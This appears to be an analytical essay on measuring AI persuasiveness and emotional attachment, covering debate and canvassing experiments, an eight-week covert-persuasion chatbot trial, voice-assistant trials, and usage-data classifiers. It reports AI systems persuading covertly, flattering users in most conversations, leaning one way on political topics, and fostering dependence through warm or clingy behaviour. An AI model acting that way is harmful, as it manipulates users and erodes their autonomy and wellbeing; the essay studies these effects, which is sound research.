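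In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. The AI and human persuaders tried to change the opinions of 6,923 people. The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the average for the AI.

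The AI also persuaded people to donate money. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a non-political chat, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

In 2024, by contrast, GPT-4o's writing was no more persuasive than professional writing overall. The two studies used different topics and different human opponents, so we can't express the change as a single figure. But the newer result is too large and consistent to dismiss, and OpenAI's 2024 findings are a poor guide to how persuasive current models can be in text.

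Much of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in the first three experiments for their opinions again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

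An AI that is less persuasive than a human in each conversation can still have more influence overall, because it can talk to many more people. A canvasser who has 20 conversations a day and shifts each listener by 5 points produces 100 points of change a day. An AI that is 65% as effective and has a million conversations produces 3.25 million points, but only if a million people agree to hear the argument, which is far from certain.

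Other researchers have tried measures that take account of this. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of persuading large numbers of voters by chatbot with that of ordinary campaigning, and considered whether people would receive the message. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI models with campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive.

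If millions of people will use a voice, comparing it with humans is useful but too narrow to be the only test. The developer should also publish the size of the effect in points and estimate how many people would hear a persuasive argument in normal use.

### Ten minutes of spoken argument

Frantzi and colleagues tested how far a spoken conversation with an AI could shift people's opinions, depending on which side the AI took. They asked 616 people in the UK to place their view on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (feminism has gone too far). Some then talked to an AI based on GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the AI to maintain one of these two views or gave it no position, but never told it to persuade anyone.

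Compared with the people who recorded their own views, those who heard the "not far enough" side moved 0.96 points towards that side, and those who heard the "too far" side moved 0.38 points towards that side. The AI with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". All three shifts were statistically significant. A developer could therefore change people's opinions unintentionally by releasing an assistant that leans one way.

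Compared with giving the AI no assigned position, instructing it to argue "not far enough" moved people's opinions by about 0.59 points, and instructing it to argue "too far" moved them by about 0.75. With a different comparison group, the AI appeared more than twice as persuasive on one side as on the other. The AI's usual leaning seems to account for much of that imbalance.

The AI also offered evidence more often in the "not far enough" conversations (98%) than in the "too far" ones (88%), where it hedged and changed the subject more. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons given by only about a quarter of the people who disagreed. There may also be fewer widely accepted arguments for the "too far" side, or people may have been reluctant to admit agreeing with it. The results cover only one topic, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

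A developer can't measure persuasion by asking users whether they felt persuaded. An AI model that coded the transcripts found flattery, or excessive efforts to avoid challenging the user, in about nine out of ten conversations. People in those conversations felt that the AI agreed with them more, were in a better mood afterwards and rated it as more persuasive, but flattery had no detectable link with how far their opinions moved. People also found the AI about equally persuasive whichever side it took, although the actual shifts in opinion differed between the sides.

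The finding about flattery is weaker than it appears because so few conversations were free of flattery that the researchers had little to compare. The 95% interval for its link with opinion change runs from about −0.54 to 0.44 points, so the effect could be as large as the smaller shifts in the experiment. The researchers also didn't assign flattery at random. To find out whether it persuades, they would need to give one group a flattering voice and another a blunt one that made the same arguments.

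The experiment also used a chain of separate programs, like ChatGPT's original voice feature, although people could interrupt. We therefore can't attribute the shifts to the expressive speech of Advanced Voice Mode or GPT-Live. The experiment had no text group to show whether speech added anything, no human speaker and no later follow-up. About 29% of the people who passed the first attention check weren't in the final sample. Most of those missing never had a conversation, which suggests technical trouble more than annoyance with the AI's views.

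### Direct comparisons of voice and text

None of these experiments tests whether the same claim is more convincing when people hear it than when they read it, a question OpenAI's red teamers raised in 2024. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing voice and text agents as sparse. They cite an experiment in which Hilde Voorveld and colleagues (2025) found that suitable intonation improved people's attitude to a brand, which is different from changing their political opinions.

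*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5's persuasiveness in text and audio. GPT-5 changed the views of both the 32 people who typed and the 24 who used audio more than a control conversation did. But with groups this small, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about half a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a considerable advantage for either voice or text. The audio group also saw a transcript, so they were reading as well as listening.

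Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message. About half barely changed their opinions, while the rest shifted sharply early on and then moved part of the way back. A developer could use the same method in a larger test to see whether a voice changes opinions in the first minute, perhaps through first impressions, or only as the arguments accumulate.

In *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers from Brigham Young University had 4,300 people talk on the phone with lifelike AI agents that used the same instructions but had either a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice. The voice's apparent gender made no overall difference to persuasion, but female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. An average can therefore hide an effect of voice that depends on the message.

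Speech might even make AI less persuasive if it limits how much information the AI can deliver. Hackenburg and colleagues trace much of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it provides. Its typed replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

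At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a voice takes about two minutes to deliver 294 words, rather than a second. A human can speak just as fast, so the AI would lose much of its advantage in volume. This could help explain why GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than human speakers in 2024, though that model was also much weaker than those of 2026. But the slowed-down AI in the text experiment produced only about 36 words a minute, so speech should fall somewhere between the slowed-down and full-speed conditions.

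Other features of speech could make it more persuasive than text. A listener can't easily reread a dubious sentence, and a warm voice may build rapport. But in studies cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, which didn't test AI voices, political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

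A developer could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to type or speak with the same model, under the same instructions, about the same policy. A third group could speak and read a transcript at the same time. A fourth would need to receive text replies at the length and pace of speech, to separate the effect of the voice's sound from the effect of the amount of information. If opinions varied with a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment, each group would need about 1,570 people for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. The four groups would total about 6,280 people, fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

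### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these experiments guarantee that people hear the argument, but in ordinary use it may never come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that guarantee. They built a chatbot platform and paid registered voters in three US states to use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions for another eight weeks.

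In one version, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy during the final survey. The platform was mainly text-based but also offered voice input and a hands-free voice mode. The main results combine text and voice use, so they can't show whether speaking made a difference.

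Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a vote, covert argument shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by about 21. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time.

The simplest explanation is that most people rarely encountered the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen one, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen.

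Rarity can't fully explain the small effect, though. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the argument because of their assignment, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their opinions changed no more. A passing remark in a chat about household bills evidently persuades much less than several minutes of argument.

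People who used the covert version were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company could make the chatbot argue more forcefully, but users and outside auditors would then notice the persuasion more easily.

These results suggest that a secret campaign by a popular chatbot would be less powerful than the survey experiments imply. They are less reassuring about people who ask for a political argument, or who talk to a voice for hours every week and so give it far more chances to persuade them. The researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so they expect even smaller effects on a more polarised one.

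In 2024, OpenAI worried, among other things, that trust in a humanlike voice would make its claims more convincing. In this experiment, the opinions of people who trusted the platform beforehand shifted by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for everyone else. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so it is unclear whether trust made people easier to persuade. To test this directly, a developer would need to vary the warmth of the voice over eight weeks while keeping its arguments the same.

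## Running trials that last for weeks

To learn whether a month with a voice leaves people lonelier or more dependent, a developer has to give people the voice for weeks, give similar people something else, and ask both groups the same questions. Red-team sessions and graded transcripts can't show this. OpenAI ran such a trial with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reported the first results in March 2025. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 11 per person per day. In October the researchers published a revised version with a different main result.

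### Choosing what to compare

A trial can compare voice with text to test whether speaking to a model matters, and compare two voices to test whether the model's manner of speaking matters. Fang and colleagues did both by randomly assigning people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with an engaging voice. Both voices came from Advanced Voice Mode, and written instructions made the engaging voice more expressive and the neutral voice more restrained.

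The researchers crossed these three conditions with three kinds of conversation. Some people got a personal topic each day, some got a non-personal one, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Crossing needs fewer participants than separate trials because each person provides data on the effects of both voice and conversation type. About 327 people used each voice condition, spread across all three kinds of conversation.

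Written instructions are an easy way to give a voice a personality, but users can undo them. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked a model partway through a conversation to change its style, for example to talk like a close friend. Models given their personality by instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. For their own trial, the researchers used a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity as it processes text, and the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A developer could use a steering vector in its own voice model.

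Using the steering vector to make the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. The trial used a narrower range of settings, but people who got a warmer model probably also got a more agreeable one. A developer that compares a warm voice with a cool one should check whether the warm one also agrees with people more.

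A trial also needs a group that doesn't use the chatbot if the developer wants to know whether using it is better than not using it, or worse. The OpenAI and MIT trial had no such group. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that included one, randomly assigning 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. The no-AI group only completed surveys at the start and end, while the others also held 12 conversations and answered questions along the way. A difference between the no-AI group and the others could therefore come partly from the others spending three weeks thinking about their problems. Giving the comparison group another daily activity, like the word games in the companion-chatbot trial, reduces this problem.

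### How much use, and for how long

Fang and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. A minimum ensures that everyone hears enough of the voice for it to have an effect, but it also hides how long people would talk if nobody asked them to, which is one of the most useful outcomes. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, so most participants seem to have done roughly what the researchers asked.

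A developer could require daily use for the first two weeks and make it optional for the next two, paying participants the same whether or not they continue. If people with the expressive voice then kept talking for longer than people with the flat one, the developer would have evidence that the voice itself makes people return.

Four weeks is a common but arbitrary length. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes a trial of AI exercise companions that lasted six months, partly because curiosity about a new health technology can fade quickly. The researchers followed people for another three months after removing the companions, since earlier work had found that some persuasive techniques weaken a person's own motivation and leave them doing less than before. The same could happen with a voice assistant. If Marta, the retired bookkeeper, gets used to the assistant prompting her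 to phone her sister, she may phone less often once it is gone, and a trial that stops on the last day of use would miss this.

### Questionnaires for four outcomes

The OpenAI and MIT trial measured four outcomes with questionnaires, and averaged the answers on each:

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | Worse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale | 1 to 4 | Higher |
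| Socialising with people | Six-item Lubben Social Network Scale | 0 to 5 | Lower |
| Emotional dependence | Nine-item Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 | Higher |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | Higher |

The outcomes need separate scores because one can improve while another gets worse. A voice that comforts Marta in the evenings could lower her loneliness score but raise her emotional dependence score. Problematic use means compulsive or unhealthy use, which needn't be emotional. Someone who can't write a short email without the chatbot may have a problem even if they feel no attachment to it.

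The Lubben scale detects isolation better than it detects a modest withdrawal from other people. Its questions cover how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with at least once a month, how many they could call on for help, and how many they can confide in. A participant who used to phone her sister every day and now phones once a month would still give the same answer to the first question. To detect this kind of change, a developer should also ask about hours spent with other people or have participants keep a short diary.

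Psychologists developed the emotional dependence scale to measure dependence on other people, and the adapted version has no agreed score above which chatbot use becomes harmful. Researchers can therefore use it to tell whether one voice produces more dependence than another, but not how many people have become unhealthily dependent.

Every Friday, Kirk and colleagues asked people milder questions about attachment, such as how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Such questions are more likely to pick up small early changes in ordinary users, but a small increase in sadness is much less worrying than a high score for dependence.

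### Dropout

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the OpenAI and MIT trial, 981 (39%) finished. If a voice influences who drops out, the groups may no longer be comparable at the end.

Suppose 1,000 people receive an expressive voice, 50 of them (5%) become dependent on it, and 390 people finish the trial. If dependent users enjoy the voice and 60% of them stay, 30 of the 390 finishers will be dependent, or 7.7%, which is above the true rate. If they find it upsetting and only 20% stay, 10 finishers will be dependent, or 2.6%, which is below the true rate.

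Other trials have kept far more of their participants. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of those who had at least one conversation, and people were no more likely to drop out with one version of the AI than with another. Participants could miss one session a week, which probably helped. Part of the difference from the OpenAI and MIT trial may be due to when each trial started counting participants, since some people enrol but never start.

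In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 28 of 183 people dropped out, 12 from the chatbot group and 16 from the word-game group. About nine in ten of them left before the day-14 survey. Because dropout comes early, a developer can have everyone use an ordinary chatbot for two weeks before assigning the voices, so that most of those likely to quit leave before they can bias the comparison. Velez and colleagues used a four-week familiarisation period for this purpose.

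Longer studies lose more participants. Zhang and colleagues lost nearly two-thirds of their Character.AI users in about a year. They corrected for this statistically by estimating how likely each person was to return and adjusting the results using those estimates. Such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left, so preventing dropout is better than correcting for it.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

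A trial with several voices and several outcomes gives a developer many chances to find something by accident. The OpenAI and MIT design has two comparisons between voice and text, two between kinds of conversation, and four outcomes, for a total of 16 tests. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be:

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56, or 56%

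Preregistration means publishing the planned comparisons before seeing the data. It stops a company from reporting only the outcomes on which its voice did well, and makes it easier for readers to spot findings that came from later exploration. Fang and colleagues preregistered their trial, as did Kirk and colleagues, who also corrected for multiple tests and listed their departures from the plan. For example, they regrouped some tests for clarity and confirmed that the original grouping gave the same pattern.

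### Care for participants

A trial of emotional reliance may cause some of the harm it is meant to detect. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the research team, and participants used it only for technical faults. The team also debriefed participants every week with educational material, and held a longer debriefing at the end about relationships with AI. Over 93% of participants agreed that they enjoyed the study.

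Participants can enjoy using a voice that is harming them, especially in a study of attachment. Before the trial, a developer should decide what it will do if a participant's loneliness score rises sharply or their answers suggest a crisis, and should give someone outside the product team the power to stop the trial. It should also plan how the trial will end and include a follow-up call, because losing the voice may upset participants who have become attached to it.

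Excluding everyone with a history of depression or severe loneliness would make a trial safer, but researchers would then learn little about the people OpenAI was most concerned about. One compromise is to start with a general sample, check the first two weeks of results, and then admit more vulnerable people under closer supervision.

### What the OpenAI and MIT trial found

In the March 2025 version, people who used either voice tended to score lower on loneliness and emotional dependence than people who typed, after the researchers adjusted for time spent using the chatbot. This advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than open-ended ones, while non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavy users.

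People who spent more time with the chatbot had worse scores on all four outcomes, regardless of voice or topic. On average, participants were less lonely after the four weeks than before, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT was responsible. People may enrol in a study at a low point and recover anyway, or feel better because researchers are taking an interest in them.

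The evidence for an effect of voice was weaker than this summary implies. When the researchers analysed the weekly scores without focusing on minutes of use, they found no significant difference between voice and text. One results table in the March version also lists 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of information left after fitting a model. Five times 981 is 4,905, so the analysis may have counted each person about five times. If it did, the standard errors could have been too small by a factor of up to √5 (about 2.2), and differences that looked significant might have been due to chance.

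The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, is the one to rely on. It reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes, so the widely repeated claim that voice protects light users from loneliness no longer has good support. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, and those who trusted it more or found it more socially attractive scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

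How reassuring is the lack of an effect? With 327 people per voice condition, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for starting scores improves this considerably. In the March regression, the coefficient for starting loneliness was 0.877, and if scores were about equally spread out at the start and end, this is also roughly the correlation between them. The detectable difference then falls to:

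0.22 × √(1 − 0.877²) ≈ 0.11 standard deviations

The trial was therefore large enough to detect a fairly small average effect on loneliness, but it could easily have missed a serious effect on a few people. If a voice made 2% of users lonelier by 1.5 standard deviations and left everyone else unchanged, average loneliness would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations.

### Assigned voices and chosen minutes

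A computer randomly assigned each participant to a voice or to typing, so people with the engaging voice were, on average, no lonelier or more trusting at the start than people who typed. If the groups had differed at the end by more than chance or dropout could explain, the voice would have been the cause. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so someone who talked for 20 minutes a day may have done so because they were already lonely.

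The regression in the March version predicted each person's final score from their starting score, their voice condition, their daily minutes, and an interaction that let the effect of voice vary with minutes. For loneliness, a simplified version might look like this:

final score = 0.20 + 0.877 × starting score + 0.02 × minutes − 0.12 × voice + 0.005 × voice × minutes

Here "voice" is 1 for somebody who speaks and 0 for somebody who types. The 0.877 comes from the trial. The other numbers are invented to reproduce the pattern the researchers first reported. Take two people who both start with a loneliness score of 2.0, one of whom uses the chatbot for 5 minutes a day and the other for 20. The predicted final scores are:

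| | Light user (5 min) | Heavy user (20 min) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.05 | 2.35 |
| Voice | 1.96 | 2.33 |

For the light user, voice is associated with a score about 0.1 points lower than text. For the heavy user, voice's advantage is only 0.02 points, and it would disappear at 24 minutes a day (0.12 ÷ 0.005). In the real trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so estimates for heavy use depend on very few people.

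In the first row, an extra 15 minutes a day goes with a loneliness score 0.3 points higher, but the regression doesn't show that the extra time caused the difference. Adjusting for the starting score accounts for much of the loneliness people brought with them, but not all of it, because a questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly. The adjustment also doesn't account for events during the trial, such as a partner leaving in the second week, which could make someone lonelier and lead them to talk to ChatGPT every evening.

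Comparing text and voice at a fixed number of minutes can leave out part of the voice's effect, because a pleasant voice may make people talk for longer. Suppose extra minutes do cause loneliness in this example, and a person who would type for 5 minutes a day speaks for 10. Their predicted score is 2.08 with voice, slightly worse than 2.05 with text, but adjusting for minutes would still make voice look better. For a launch decision, the developer should first compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they used it.

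To test the effect of time spent talking, the developer could also assign it, asking one group to talk for 5 minutes a day and another for 30. This would support a causal claim about talking time, but not about use that people find hard to stop.

### How far the trial applies to ordinary users

Participants received $100 for taking part for four weeks. Payment probably kept some people talking who would otherwise have lost interest, and it may have attracted people who treated the conversations as a task. Both effects would make attachment less likely than among people who seek out a voice for company.

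Participants also typically talked to ChatGPT for only a few minutes a day. Marta's two hours a night would be more than four times the daily average of the heaviest participant. A null result from this trial is therefore only weak evidence about people who spend their evenings with ChatGPT.

Participants reported all four outcomes themselves, and people may be embarrassed to admit that they depend on a chatbot. Random assignment helps because embarrassment would affect text and voice users alike, unless the voice itself changed how willing they were to admit dependence.

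*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* addresses the trial's artificial setting by pairing it with an analysis of real ChatGPT use. The paper calls the two approaches highly complementary, since the trial offers more control and the usage data show how people behave by choice. Both linked very heavy use to signs of dependence. The agreement makes the link more credible, but neither method shows whether heavy use causes dependence or dependence causes heavy use.

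The trial also came too late to inform the launch of Advanced Voice Mode. Its first results appeared more than seven months after OpenAI had called for longer studies in the GPT-4o system card. The researchers had expected real-time speech to affect emotional well-being more than text does, but the four-week trial found no such difference. Either result would have been useful to know before the launch.

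### Later trials of attachment

Kirk and colleagues found clearer effects than the OpenAI and MIT researchers did, but they studied typed conversations. Each of their 2,028 participants used one of five versions of Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 model. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The researchers called the warmer ones "relationship-seeking" because they joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in getting to know the user.

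Averaged over the month, people with the warmer versions felt 6.0 points sadder on a 100-point scale when the week's conversations ended than people with the colder versions. They felt 10.3 points better understood, and their reliance on the AI was 2.7 points higher. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was 5.8 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). But there was no sign that the warmer versions changed their mental health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) in emotional health and 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) in social health, which combined loneliness and social connections.

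These results can be reconciled with those of the OpenAI and MIT trial. Neither trial found that the AI's assigned manner changed loneliness within a month. Kirk and colleagues did find changes in attachment, but they had about 800 people on each side of the comparison, questions that could detect smaller changes, and versions of the AI that differed in what they said as well as how they said it. The neutral and engaging voices in the OpenAI and MIT trial may have been too similar to produce a measurable difference.

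Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting and fell at the highest one, perhaps because people found so much warmth from a machine off-putting. The researchers rated 100 other models and estimated that the typical 2025 release lay a little more than halfway between the neutral setting and the one with the strongest effect. A developer that tests only a flat voice and an extremely emotional one could therefore miss the version that produces the most attachment, which may also be the one it plans to sell.

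Averages can hide people who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person changed over the month. In 23% of participants, sadness at the end of the conversations rose while enjoyment fell. The researchers treated this pattern as a signal of dependency because it resembles wanting something more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show the pattern for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one. The estimate was one more for every 11 people when the warmer version discussed emotional topics and the colder one discussed politics.

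These numbers describe a mild pattern. The researchers classified people by whether each trend went up or down, so even a very small rise in sadness counted. The approaching goodbye may also have raised the sadness scores. The 23% figure is not an estimate of how many people became dependent, but the comparison between versions is still informative because everyone faced the same ending.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* examined a question closer to OpenAI's original worry about relationships. Participants in the AI groups discussed personal problems four times a week for three weeks, often ones where they were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship. Over time, the sycophantic AI made dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding. Developers can learn the most from the comparison with the neutral AI, because both groups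 had the same number of conversations.

That four-group experiment did not compare voice with text, and neither did Kirk and colleagues or the companion-chatbot trial. Velez and colleagues let participants choose whether to use voice over eight weeks, and measured political opinion. The OpenAI and MIT trial therefore remains the main randomised evidence on whether speaking to an AI for weeks increases emotional dependence, but it used turn-based voices from before GPT-Live. No published trial appears to have assigned people to a full-duplex voice for several weeks and measured their attachment to it.

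### Fitting a trial into a launch schedule

A developer needs about eight weeks for a four-week trial, allowing two weeks to recruit people and collect their starting scores and two more for analysis. OpenAI had that much time with GPT-4o, since about 12 weeks passed between the May demonstration and the system card.

The bigger difficulty is that the model keeps changing. A trial that starts eight weeks before launch uses an early version, and engineers may change the voice's tone or how readily it interrupts during the trial. GPT-Live-1.1 followed GPT-Live-1 after about three months, so a full trial for every update would take more than half the time between releases.

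A developer can run a long trial once for each new design, such as the change from turn-taking to full-duplex speech, and a short trial for each later update. If people in the short trial respond to the update much as they did to the version in the long trial, the earlier results remain a reasonable guide. If the update seems warmer or people talk to it for longer, the developer has a reason to run the long trial again.

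A short trial can detect smaller effects on some outcomes than on others. The table below shows how many people each of two groups would need for an 80% chance of detecting the differences between warmer and colder versions that Kirk and colleagues reported. These numbers apply if answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and each person answers once.

| Outcome | Difference (out of 100) | People per group |
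|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 | about 70 |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 | about 130 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | 6.0 | about 390 |
| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 | about 1,920 |

Whether people see the AI as a friend or a tool is a good candidate for a one-week trial, because that view had already formed by the first weekly survey and barely changed afterwards. A one-week trial with a few hundred people could also show whether a new voice makes them feel more understood than the old one did.

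Effects on reliance and disclosure take longer to appear in full. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI more than people who discussed politics, by 7.2 points after one week and 10.1 after four. Over the same period, the gap between the two groups in how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points. A one-week trial would have detected about 70% of the first difference but only 45% of the second. It is less clear when the wish for future AI companionship changes, because the researchers found no change after a single conversation and otherwise measured it only at the end of the month.

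One conversation can have effects that last for days. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. A week later, those who had used it were less distressed than a group that only answered questionnaires. The recruitment target was just 220 people. But the chatbot was meant to reduce distress that participants already had, which is quicker than waiting for a new attachment to form.

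A developer can also start the four-week trial early and look at the results after one week. It should plan this look in advance and set a stricter threshold for it, because testing twice at the 5% level raises the risk of a false alarm to about 8%. A clear increase in attachment after a week would be reason enough to delay the launch and change the voice. Without such an increase, the trial would continue, since effects that take a month would not have appeared yet.

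## Using evidence from real users before the next launch

Developers learn little from paid trials about people who choose to talk to a voice for two hours a night. A developer that already sells a voice has records of such people. OpenAI studied the use of Advanced Voice Mode in late 2024, and promised longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance when it launched GPT-Live in July 2026. These records show how people behave without an assigned task, but they make it hard to tell what the voice caused.

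### Labelling conversations without reading them

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes 25 automatic classifiers, each a question that a language model answers about a conversation. OpenAI based them on published research and on data that included the GPT-4o red-teaming sessions.

Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If one applies, the model then checks related questions from a list of 20 narrower ones. Some concern the user, such as whether they prefer the chatbot to people for emotional discussions. Others concern the assistant, such as whether it calls the user "honey" or makes clingy demands.

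For the study, OpenAI kept the labels but not the conversations, and no employee read the conversations. OpenAI made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. If Marta, the retired bookkeeper, had told the voice that it was easier to talk to than her friends, OpenAI could have counted the remark without any employee reading it.

The classifiers used only English transcripts, so they would have missed a sob or a weary tone. OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and warned that individual labels could be wrong. Some survey evidence supports the labels, though. Among about 400 people who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the broad classifiers more often.

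### Tracking heavy users

OpenAI compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of its users. Anyone among the top 1,000 senders of Advanced Voice Mode messages on any day of the study counted as a heavy user from then on. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and triggered the one for pet names more than twice as often.

Even among heavy users, a few people accounted for most of the emotional cues. OpenAI studied about 6,000 of them who spoke mainly English. Most of these users triggered most classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. An average would hide this pattern. If 90 people have emotional conversations 1% of the time and 10 people have them 40% of the time, the average is 4.9%, although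 nobody in the group has them at that rate.

OpenAI also followed heavy users over about three months and fitted a trend line to each person's daily rate. Most trends were flat or falling, and a minority rose. The falling trends offer limited reassurance because people entered the group on an unusually busy day, so some decline was likely anyway. OpenAI also couldn't tell whether a rising trend came from the model or from events in the person's life, such as a bereavement.

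The November 2024 survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Its questions included whether people would be upset if they lost access to ChatGPT or if its voice changed significantly. Heavy users and other respondents gave broadly similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views.

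OpenAI offered the survey through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, but Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. Anyone who used ChatGPT only by voice on a phone would never have seen the questions. A developer planning a new voice should ask the questions inside the voice app and repeat them after the launch.

### Why people who choose voice differ

The finding that most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text came from a separate sample of 398,707 conversations. The sample also included Standard Voice Mode, the older chain of three programs, which triggered the classifiers slightly more often than Advanced Voice Mode did. We would expect the opposite if expressive speech were the main cause. The researchers suggested this was because people had not yet got used to the newer voice.

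Part of the gap between voice and text could come from the method. A conversation counted if a single message triggered a classifier, so longer conversations had more chances to trigger one by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages, it would wrongly flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 26% of 30-message ones. People may also split a question over several messages when speaking but put it into one when typing.

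The people themselves probably differ too. Marta might choose voice because her evenings are quiet and she wants company, while her nephew types because he needs a spreadsheet formula. Suppose lonely people have emotional conversations 20% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time, whether they type or speak. If 30% of voice users and 3% of text users are lonely, the rates will be:

Voice: 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 1% = 6.7%

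Text: 0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 1% ≈ 1.6%

Emotional conversations would be about four times as common in voice, even though voice had no effect on anyone. Randomly assigning the same people to voice or text would put about the same share of lonely people in each group, and the gap would disappear.

The usage data and the four-week randomised trial can disagree without either being wrong. The usage data show who chooses voice and what they talk about, while the trial estimates what happens when people use a voice that someone else chose for them. Nearly 70% of the trial's participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. The researchers concluded that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

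Another possibility is that voice strongly affects only the people who seek it out. The usage data could not separate that effect from users' existing loneliness, and the trial included too few of these people to rule it out. Comparing each person's spoken conversations with their typed ones would control for lasting personality differences, but Marta might still choose voice on her worst evenings, which would bias the comparison.

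### Where the 0.15% estimate comes from

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of people active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI used its guidance on emotional reliance to look for signs of unhealthy attachment in current traffic. It said these were initial estimates that might change significantly.

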